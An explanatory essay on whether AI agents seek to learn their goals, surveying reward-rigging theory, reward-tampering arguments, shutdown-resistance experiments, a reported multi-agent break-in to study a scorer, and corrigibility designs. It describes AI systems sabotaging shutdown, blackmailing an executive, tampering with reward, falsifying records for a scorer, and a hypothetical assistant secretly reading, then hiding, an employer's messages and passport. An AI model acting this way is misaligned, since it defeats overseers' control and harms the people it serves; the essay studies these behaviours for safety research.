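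Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one. The matching reward functions can be strange, which makes this result less reassuring. In the middle case, when both parents say "banker", the matching reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

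An unriggable process can also allow blatant manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if its side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

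A riggable process can also lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

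Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The standard agent took its goal from whichever parent it asked first, and gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. The comparison agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and the experimenters treated her answer as correct.

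| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its score by the correct goal | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they always agree | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

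In the first case, the standard agent makes a detour to collect an answer it can already predict. In the second, it refuses information it could get without effort, because the answer would take away an easy goal. A designer who saw only the detour might mistake it for a healthy interest in learning.

The comparison agent shows how to make a learning process uninfluenceable. As with Bostrom's envelope, an agent told to maximise a reward that somebody has already written down can only try to find out what it is. If people tell it to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own. People could instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would otherwise have written.

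The drawback is that designers must settle in advance what counts as the goal. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So if people can change their minds about a machine's goal, the machine can manipulate what they decide.

An agent with no reason to rig its own source may still have a reason to rig another agent's. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers several agents that each learn a reward function from people, and points out that one agent can gain by changing what another learns. If a second assistant needs the same restaurant table for a different client, the first assistant might persuade that client to prefer Thursday.

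### Incentives to observe and to control

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for such motives in a causal influence diagram, in which arrows between variables show what affects what. One variable is the agent's decision and at least one is its utility. They prove two criteria that are relevant to a person's answer.

An agent can benefit from observing a variable that its decision does not affect if the variable could provide information about its utility beyond what its other observations provide. It can have an instrumental control incentive, a reason to influence a variable as a means to utility, if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision through the variable to its utility. Both criteria identify incentives that the diagram allows, but whether the agent has them depends on the actual numbers.

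Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system can gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then no longer gains by changing the user's opinions, but only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked.

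The two-goal agent decides how to ask and then which act to do, but the criteria apply to only one decision at a time. By the time the agent chooses its act, the person has already answered, so the agent can benefit from observing the answer but can no longer control it. To study the first decision, we can fix the second by assuming that the agent always does whichever act the answer supports.

| Does a path of arrows run from how the agent asks... | The answer reports the goal | The answer determines the goal |
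|---|---|---|
| through the answer to the score? | Yes | Yes |
| through the goal to the score? | No | Yes |

The agent therefore has an incentive to control the answer even when the answer only reports the goal. In that case, the incentive is to make the answer accurate, since a clear question is worth 84 points and a leading one 60. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had noted that an agent may value intervening on a variable only because doing so improves its information. To find a motive for rigging, a designer has to look for a path in the diagram that passes through the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so the diagram would not show whether the agent gained 16 points by rigging or a hundredth of a point.

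The diagram also has to match what the agent believes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) studies an agent confined with a human operator in a closed room. The designers' diagram shows no useful path to the outside, but the agent might still wonder whether it could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room. If nobody has tampered with the agent's memory, its past observations may fit that theory as well as they fit the designers' diagram. The paper therefore warns against inferring that an agent will behave well just because its diagram has good properties.

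### Testing where the reward comes from

Researchers had worried about this in reward-driven systems for some time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that if a person helps supply an agent's reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and then avoiding correction.

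Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They argued that the agent's attempt to learn what its reward depends on would lead it to tamper. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the theory that its reward is the number on the box and the theory that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the first theory. From then on, it gets the most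 reward by controlling what the camera sees and stopping anyone from interfering.

The argument has six assumptions.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of theories about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the box theory as vastly more plausible than the camera theory.
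4. Experiments lose it little.
5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, who try to stop it.

A version of the two-goal example shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose improving the world scores 70 a day under either theory. Faking the number scores 100 a day if the camera theory is right and 0 if the box theory is right, and the agent gives the camera theory a probability of 0.4. Without a test, the agent improves the world and scores 70 a day. If it first tests which theory is right, it expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82 a day afterwards. If the test takes a whole day, during which the agent scores nothing, it should run the test as long as it cares about at least seven days. If it gave the camera theory a probability of only one in a thousand, it would need to care about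 more than six years for the test to be worthwhile.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. The third fails for a chess program, because the theory that its reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving planet Earth and a computer that records the result. The fourth fails for a short-sighted agent, which has too little to gain from experiments. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

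The interviewers suggest teaching the agent that paper in front of the camera does not count, by showing it examples marked as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent can still adopt the theory that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has marked the reading as invalid. Enough such examples might make the camera theory too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he would like someone to investigate this.

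They also ask whether other capable machines could keep the agent in check. Cohen thinks the agent could offer these guards maximal reward forever, which they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes the guards would tamper with their own rewards if they could, so it does not apply to guards for which one of the first four assumptions fails.

A deeper objection is that a trained agent need not want reward. The interviewers cite Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and compare training to breeding the best dog from each litter, where no dog has to learn that anyone is choosing between them. Cohen answers that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. He also doubts that a machine could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

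This answer shows that a versatile agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that the agent will treat that evidence as the goal. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx compares reward to the image on the retina, which people use to judge distance but which is not what they are judging. On this view, manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that cares only whether a man named John Smith is healthy, and so will not choose to delude itself.

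These two kinds of agent could run the same experiment with the paper and draw opposite conclusions. An agent that wants the reward itself learns that it should control the camera, while one that treats the reward as information about the world learns that paper can make the camera give a false reading, and so has a reason to keep paper away from it. Ordinary training may not determine which kind designers get, because both do equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

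The argument's most extreme conclusion depends on the last two assumptions. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera, then eliminates anyone who might remove it. The agent would keep using energy to guard the camera against ever less likely threats, and could leave people too little to grow food. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a weaker agent would probably not try this, because people would notice and switch it off. If so, an agent's good behaviour while it is weak does not show that it would leave the camera alone once it was strong enough to stop them.

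### Accurate but intrusive learning

An agent that wants only to learn the truth can still treat people badly to get it. Suppose the employer doesn't answer the phone, but the assistant can learn which booking the employer wants from the employer's private messages. With the scores of 100 and 60, this information is worth 24 points. Reading the messages doesn't change what the employer wants, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, and no path runs from the reading through the goal to the score. The assistant therefore passes every test for manipulation, even though it invades the employer's privacy.

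Only the candidate goals can give the assistant a reason to stop. If it thinks there is a probability p that the employer would mind, and that this would lower the score by 50, it should leave the messages alone when p is above 0.48. This threshold is much lower when the assistant can probably learn from a less intrusive source. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the employer will call back in time, the messages are worth only 2.4 points, and the assistant should leave them alone when p is above about 0.05.

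The assistant could also ask for permission. If p is 0.3, reading without asking is worth 84 − 0.3 × 50 = 69. Asking and respecting the answer is worth 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 60 = 76.8, provided the employer refuses only when the intrusion would matter. So uncertainty about what people want can make an agent more respectful in how it learns. But if half of the employers who wouldn't mind would refuse anyway, asking is worth 68.4, which is less than 69, so the assistant reads the messages without asking.

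An assistant that has read its employer's messages and expects to need them again would have a reason to hide what it did. People may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and an employer who found out might stop writing candidly, which would make the messages a less accurate source. Keeping a source available can be just as intrusive. If there is an even chance that a flight would put the employer out of reach until it was too late, preventing the flight is worth 12 points to the assistant, so it might hide the employer's passport.

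Some of the ways Armstrong lists to bias an answer could also make it more accurate. An agent could wait to ask until people are alert instead of tired, or threaten them to get the truth instead of a convenient reply. It could also experiment on them, for example by cancelling the employer's dinner to see whether anyone complains.

Designers could make this worse by rewarding curiosity. Armstrong suggests it may be advisable to build an agent that actively seeks out its values, at least at first. If the assistant got a 10-point bonus for learning the goal, the value of p above which it would leave the messages unread would rise from 0.48 to 0.68. And if none of its candidate goals gave any weight to privacy, p would be zero and stay there, so the assistant would treat even an angry message about its snooping only as a source of clues about Friday.

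## Looking for the drive in existing AI systems

Suppose an office manager sends an assistant home and finds the assistant still at the desk an hour later. The assistant may be waiting for the employer to call and say which booking is right. But an assistant who had already decided to book lunch might stay to finish the booking, and another might simply dislike being sent home. Similarly, when an AI system resists shutdown, researchers can't tell from the resistance alone whether the system is trying to keep learning its goals, trying to finish something it has already decided to do, or simply averse to being shut down.

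The two-goal example suggests what to vary in a test. Suppose again that people would score 70 under either goal if they switched the agent off, and that the act of resisting shutdown loses no points.

| | No sensor | 80% sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives goal 1 a probability of 0.6 | Expects 60, allows shutdown | Expects 80, resists |
| The agent already knows the right goal | Expects 100, resists | Expects 100, resists |

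The agent resists shutdown in three of the four cases, but only the uncertain agent with the sensor does so in order to learn. The agent that knows its goal loses the most by shutting down, so resistance alone is, if anything, a sign that an agent knows its goal. A better sign of the drive would be that access to a source of information makes an uncertain agent more resistant but has no effect on a certain one.

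A test therefore has to vary how uncertain the system is about its task and which sources it can consult, then record whether it asks, protects the source or resists interruption. Protection is the most informative of these, because the uncertain agent would give up as much as 10 points to save its sensor from an even chance of failure, while the certain agent would give up nothing. The test also needs a useless source for comparison, such as the 60 per cent sensor, because a system that protected both sensors equally might protect anything, useful or not. Finally, the missing information has to concern the goal, because an assistant who knows that the employer wants lunch, but not which restaurants are open, also has a reason to keep the phone charged.

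### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research began the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen language models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in all, and resistance rates of up to 97 per cent for some models.

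An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

These results support the claim that some models will sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. They don't show a drive to learn the goal, because a model certain that it should solve the problems would behave the same way.

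In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed a simpler explanation: the models could not tell which instruction took priority. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeating each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a shutdown and says to comply | 84% |
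| The prompt adds that complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. This counts against a strong survival drive, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild one could remain.

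Their results also contain the best sign of goal uncertainty in any of the shutdown tests. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of cases in the first version and 89 per cent in the second. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

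But the test can't show whether Gemini was trying to resolve that doubt. It counted any action other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply, including reading the shutdown script. Gemini could have read the script to find out what it was supposed to do or to find a way to disable it. The clearer prompt doesn't settle this either, because it both removes the doubt and orders the model to stop. A more informative test would leave the priority unclear and let the model ask. A model that delayed only to learn would ask, and would then shut down if told to.

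A Palisade researcher has replied that the two teams largely agree, saying that Palisade never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and also thinks the models were mainly trying to complete the task. The researcher added that an instruction giving shutdown precedence did not stop every model Palisade tested from resisting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setting and found them less effective than their own prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance would return if the task seemed more urgent or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

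More recent tests record the reasons models give for resisting shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents at work into shutdown tests and compares seven models across six kinds of request. When the request cited an emergency in a live system, models that refused mostly questioned whether it was genuine. When the shutdown was scheduled, they mostly put the task first. The first reason could reflect uncertainty about the goal, much as the assistant might wonder whether the manager's order really came from the employer. But in one run, a model called Kimi still put off a scheduled shutdown after verifying it, because the model had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. A model's stated reason may also differ from the cause of its behaviour.

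An unfinished task does not explain every case. Anthropic threatened models with decommissioning in a simulated company. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. A comment under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes Anthropic's finding that most models still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up. None of the reasoning quoted in the comment expresses a wish to learn what the goal was.

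### Asking when the request is unclear

The mildest form of the drive would be a tendency to ask when a request leaves the goal unclear. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, giving them underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the session. That may be too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo, although an agent may discover what is missing only after it starts work.

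To attribute these questions to uncertainty, one would compare how often agents ask them with how often they ask when given complete versions of the same tasks. It is also hard to tell why an agent doesn't ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to vague research requests into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. An agent that states an assumption may have judged correctly that asking would gain little, as the two-goal agent does when it has a good compromise. An agent that doesn't notice the gap in effect has a settled goal.

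*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks with a simulated user and found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. An agent that valued information about its goal would ask only when an answer could change what it did, so a model that asks many questions may simply have learned to ask.

*LHAW* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of information itself. It removes information from long tasks and measures how much performance falls, then how much of the loss models recover by asking. It also varies the apparent downside of asking and calculates the improvement per question. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates missing goals from missing facts. Each task has one complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or absent. The paper also shows that the same change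 to the software around a model can help one model and harm another, so a difference in how often two systems ask may have little to do with the models.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closest of these studies to isolating goal uncertainty. The experimenters took 400 situations from simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder. They left everything else the same, including the record of what the agent had done so far. A model then gave ten responses in each situation, and could either act or ask for clarification.

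The models sometimes acted even when the description was missing. Acting can be sensible if the earlier steps suggest what to do next, so the experimenters separated those cases from ones where the choice was still open. Acting without asking when the choice is open is evidence against a strong drive to learn the goal, but it could also result from a habit of always producing an action. Since the models could only act or ask, the results don't show whether they would have protected a source or resisted interruption.

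### An assistant that is uncertain by design

It is hard to know what an ordinary language model believes about its goal, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that is uncertain about its goal by design. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The two share a score, gaining a point for each correct change to a block and losing one for each mistake. The assistant's neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to choose an action.

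The experimenters compared it with an assistant that they trained to imitate a human helper. With a simulated person, they obtained these averages:

| Assistant | Actions the person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The new assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

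This supports part of the hope behind the off-switch game, that a machine unsure of its goal can treat a correction as evidence and act on it. But the advantage over the imitator may come partly from planning ahead rather than from uncertainty itself. Another assistant, trained in the same game by a standard method, knew just as little about the plan and built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for it to learn much beyond the fact that placing blocks usually lost points, though an observer might have taken its inaction for caution.

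The experiment can't show whether the assistant would protect its means of learning, because the assistant can only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing. It can't ask questions, and it has no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a variant of the assistant that got credit only for its own actions might have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could do the building itself. That incentive would come from how the reward was divided, not from a drive to learn.

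### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

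The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, and 25 were also following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. AI systems classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

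Some agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but could show the others how the scorer worked. One reasoned that its own prospects were probably near zero already, so the sacrifice was rational. Another agent abandoned a planned trick on the scorer because it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and carried perhaps a 20 per cent risk. Both weighed possible gains against possible losses, much as the two-goal agent does when deciding whether to risk destruction for a better sensor.

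The incident therefore supports the claim that current systems will go to great lengths, and break rules, for information they expect to use. It is less clear that this information was about their goal, because the agents knew what the test demanded but not what would pass. The instructions told each agent to exploit a specific weakness in a program and warned that any other approach would fail. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. The agents had already found answers that the real scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had got them.

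An agent can learn its goal by learning how it is scored, even if, unlike the agents in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 argument, it doesn't want the score itself. A student can learn what an examiner cares about from a marking scheme, but not by forging the marks. Agents in the incident developed ways to falsify the records they thought the scorer would read, which makes sense only if they wanted to pass whether or not they had done the task.

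These agents most likely had a fairly settled goal, to pass, and were uncertain about a fact, namely what the scorer would accept. They may also have joined because training had taught them to cooperate with other agents, a possibility METR mentions but did not investigate. Researchers could test whether an agent wants the score itself or uses it as evidence of what the user wants. They could tell the agent that the scorer accepts some work the user would reject, then see whether it exploits the fault.

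### A decisive test

None of these studies varies the agent's uncertainty about its goal while also threatening the source that could resolve it. A test could combine the goal variants of *AM-Bench* and the question tool of *LHAW* with a shutdown like Palisade's, but it would still have to rule out the possibility that the agent resisted shutdown just to finish the task.

Suppose that after an agent shuts down, an equally capable replacement reads any note the agent left and does whichever act then looks better. The replacement cannot read the sensor. An agent that already knows the goal can write it down and stop at once, since the score will be 100 whether or not it continues. An uncertain agent that stops at once expects its replacement to do A and score 60. If it waits for the sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and leaves a note of the report, it expects a score of 80.

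| Agent | Gain from delaying the shutdown until the report |
|---|---|
| Uncertain, with the 80% sensor | 20 |
| Uncertain, with the 60% sensor | 0 |
| Uncertain, with no sensor | 0 |
| Knows the goal, with either sensor | 0 |

An agent that wanted to survive, or to finish the task itself, would have a reason to delay shutdown in every row. An agent that wanted only to learn the goal would delay shutdown in the first row until it had written the note, and then accept it. With 1,000 runs in each row, the rates of delay in two rows would rarely differ by more than about 4 percentage points by chance alone.

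The same set-up can test whether the agent protects its source of information. Instead of stopping the agent, the experimenters could announce that a routine clean-up will soon delete the source, and let the agent save it by giving up some of its score. They could then raise the number of points required until the agent stopped saving the source, and compare that number with the value of the information.

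The agent has to believe what it reads about the replacement and the sensor, which is doubtful if it suspects a puzzle, as Gemini often did. The experimenters would also need several wordings of each version, because changing the prompt greatly changed Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results. If an agent never delayed, the experimenters would have to check whether it had noticed that its goal was unclear, perhaps with the categories from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. This check would be easier with the Minecraft assistant, because its network gives a probability for every block. An experimenter could add an off switch and see how uncertain the assistant was when someone reached for it.

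## Keeping the wish to learn without the resistance

The employer wants an assistant who keeps trying to find out about Friday but goes home when the office manager says so. To get this from a machine, designers can make people its best source of information, make it doubt what it learns, compensate it for shutdown, or remove its preferences about how long it runs. As before, the two-goal agent expects 80 if it stays on and uses its sensor, and expects people to score 70 under either goal if they switch it off.

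### Make people the best source

An agent expects to score 100 points if it asks someone who knows the goal and 80 if it relies on its own sensor, so it prefers to ask as long as asking loses it fewer than 20 points. Designers can keep that loss small by making sure someone is available to answer.

This gives the agent a reason to protect the person but not the person's power to shut it down, since the agent would gain by disabling the switch once it had its answer. Designers could change that by having people stop answering if the switch stops working. Suppose the agent faces a new pair of goals every day. People answer its question each morning, then switch it off for the rest of the day with probability 0.1. If it leaves the switch alone, it averages 97 a day. If it disables the switch after hearing an answer, it gets 100 that day but only 80 on each later day. It should leave the switch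 alone until the last day, when it has no more answers to lose.

This arrangement takes up people's time every day. It fails if the agent's own sensor becomes more than 97 per cent accurate, or if the agent can force people to answer.

### Make the agent doubt its own learning

A designer could instead make the agent unsure that it will learn the right thing. Suppose the agent believes there is a probability q that what it learns will lead it to a worthless act. Staying on is then worth 80 × (1 − q), which is less than the 70 it expects from shutdown if q is above 12.5 per cent. If the agent has no such doubt about doing A at once, which is worth 60, it still prefers to learn before acting as long as q is below 25 per cent. When q is between 12.5 and 25 per cent, the agent therefore values its sensor and also accepts shutdown.

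However, an agent with this much doubt would switch itself off without waiting for an order. To be useful, it should have little doubt until people try to switch it off. Thorstad thinks a request to stop could raise its doubt because the request is a credible sign that continuing might end in catastrophe. He compares this to his dog, who picked something up on a walk but dropped it when asked. A small doubt is enough if the possible harm is large. If failed learning would score −10,000 instead of 0, the agent should accept shutdown when q is above about 0.1 per cent. This works only if the agent cares about the harm people are worried about. Thorstad accepts that an agent badly confused about human preferences, or unconcerned with them, might ignore the request, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents has to argue for that assumption.

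In the Arbital article on deference, Yudkowsky objects that an agent aware of a flaw in its reasoning will try to correct for it. If it learns that its sensor's wires are crossed, it can do the opposite of what the sensor suggests. If it doesn't know where the flaw is, it can look for it. Suppose q is 20 per cent, so that staying on is worth 64 and shutdown is worth 70. If the agent can stay on, check whether its learning has gone wrong and shut down only if it has, it expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78. It therefore resists shutdown so that it can check itself, just as the original agent resisted so that it could read its sensor.

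Knowing about a flaw is not always enough to correct it. Drunk people who realise that their judgement is poor are still drunk, so they can have good reason to hand over their car keys. But they expect to be sober by morning, and will then want the keys back. To accept shutdown reliably, the agent would have to distrust all its conclusions except that it should shut down, even after every check it could make.

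### Compensate the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a machine at the first hint of defection. This gives the machine a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the machine indifferent to the explosion. As the *Forum digest* (2015) explains the method, designers add rewards to the utility function so that the agent gets the same utility whether or not people intervene. For a shutdown button, the rule is

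utility after a press = score after a press + E[score | no press] − E[score | press]

For the two-goal agent, the compensation is 80 − 70 = 10 points. It then expects 80 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will give up nothing to prevent or cause a press. With a perfect sensor, the compensation would be 30. The agent still wants to learn its goal, because a better sensor raises its score.

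*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied this method and others like it. The goal was an agent that would shut down when someone pressed the button, would not prevent or cause a press, would build only helpers that also obeyed the button, and would otherwise do its normal work well. The paper concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all these requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

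The main difficulty is that a compensated agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. It would not give up even one point to repair a broken switch, and it would dismantle a working one if it had a use for the parts. It also has no reason to make its helpers obey the button. Holtman reports that Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the requirement that helpers obey it.

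The agent will also give up too much to protect its sensor. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that people will press the button before the agent can use the sensor's report. The sensor then adds 10 points on average to the actual score, but the compensated agent values it at 20. It would give up 15 points to save the sensor, which would lower the actual average score by 5 points.

A compensated agent can even gain by arranging its own shutdown, which is behavior that researchers call managing the news. Suppose B scores 80 when goal 2 is right, and the agent will learn the right goal before it acts. If nobody presses the button, it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. Now suppose it can first set up a device that gets people to press the button if goal 2 turns out to be right. It will then keep running only when goal 1 is right, so its expected score without a press is 100. The compensation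 uses that figure, so the agent expects 100 after a press too. The device lowers the actual average from 92 to 88, because people score only 70 after a press, yet the agent would give up to 8 points to have it.

### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman's 2019 paper describes a safety layer intended to repair the compensation method. The layer changes the utility function of any agent that maximises utility. An agent with the layer works out the compensation itself, as Armstrong's "indifferent" agent does.

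In Holtman's simulated car factory, people normally press the button after step 6 of 25. The agent must then switch from making petrol cars to making electric ones, which loses it 10 points on each of the remaining 19 steps. Without the layer, an agent that could delay the press by at least one and a half steps with each round of lobbying put it off until the simulation ended. If later rewards are not discounted, compensation of 190 points would remove the reason to lobby.

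Holtman proves that an agent with the layer meets all the requirements Soares and colleagues set, and one of his own. It also has a reason to protect the key parts of its layer, whereas a simple compensated agent would let its switch decay. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack. His later work describes an agent that meets all these requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list is incomplete.

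Holtman suggests adding the layer to agents that learn their goals from people. If such an agent manipulated people into making it less willing to accept further corrections, the layer would still give them an emergency stop. The layer would not prevent the manipulation from starting, and Holtman warns that people may not survive the discovery of a loophole in an agent's goals.

### Remove preferences about how long to run

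Elliott Thornley's proposal removes the need for exact compensation. Designers would train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation from start to shutdown. Early versions of *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), by Thornley, Roman and colleagues, call this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. A 2026 version calls it the POST-Agents Proposal, after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

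Here, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it picks between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from valuing the options equally. If the agent valued a short run and a long run equally, one extra point for the long run would make it choose the long run every time. An agent that lacks a preference keeps choosing at random no matter how much the long run improves.

The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why an ordinary utility function cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose the agent should give something up to raise its score from 80 to 100 while it is running, but give up nothing to cause or prevent shutdown, whether running would score 80 or 100. The utility function would then have to value shutdown the same as each score, so it could not value 100 above 80.

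Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent trained in this way is neutral, meaning roughly that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. To see how this affects the value of information, suppose the two-goal agent does A on day 1 for 60 points. If it is still running on day 2, it can act on its sensor's report for another 80. People want to shut it down after day 1, and they have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it doesn't resist. Resisting lowers that chance to 10 per cent but loses the agent 5 points on day 1.

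| | Score if it stops after day 1 | Score if it stops after day 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 60 | 140 | 68 |
| Resist shutdown | 55 | 135 | 127 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown, while a neutral agent compares the two options at each length and allows it, because allowing shutdown is 5 points better in both columns. A perfect sensor would raise the figures in the second column to 160 and 155, but the neutral agent would still allow shutdown. Whatever it could learn on day 2 raises both figures in that column equally, so information cannot give it a reason to make day 2 more likely.

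The agent can still have a reason to learn. Under slightly stronger conditions, it maximises expected utility as if its actions could not affect when people shut it down. It gives each possible length of time before shutdown a fixed weight, say 0.1 for one day and 0.9 for ten days. If reading the sensor takes all of day 1, doing A every day is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 600 = 546, while reading the sensor first is worth 0.9 × 720 = 648. The agent therefore reads the sensor and has a reason to keep it working.

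*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines a similar idea with goal uncertainty. It models each act as a pair, the work to do and whether to shut down, and requires that preferences about either part not depend on preferences about the other. A robot can then learn which recipe someone likes without changing its preferences about shutting down.

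### Can neutrality last, and is it worth the loss?

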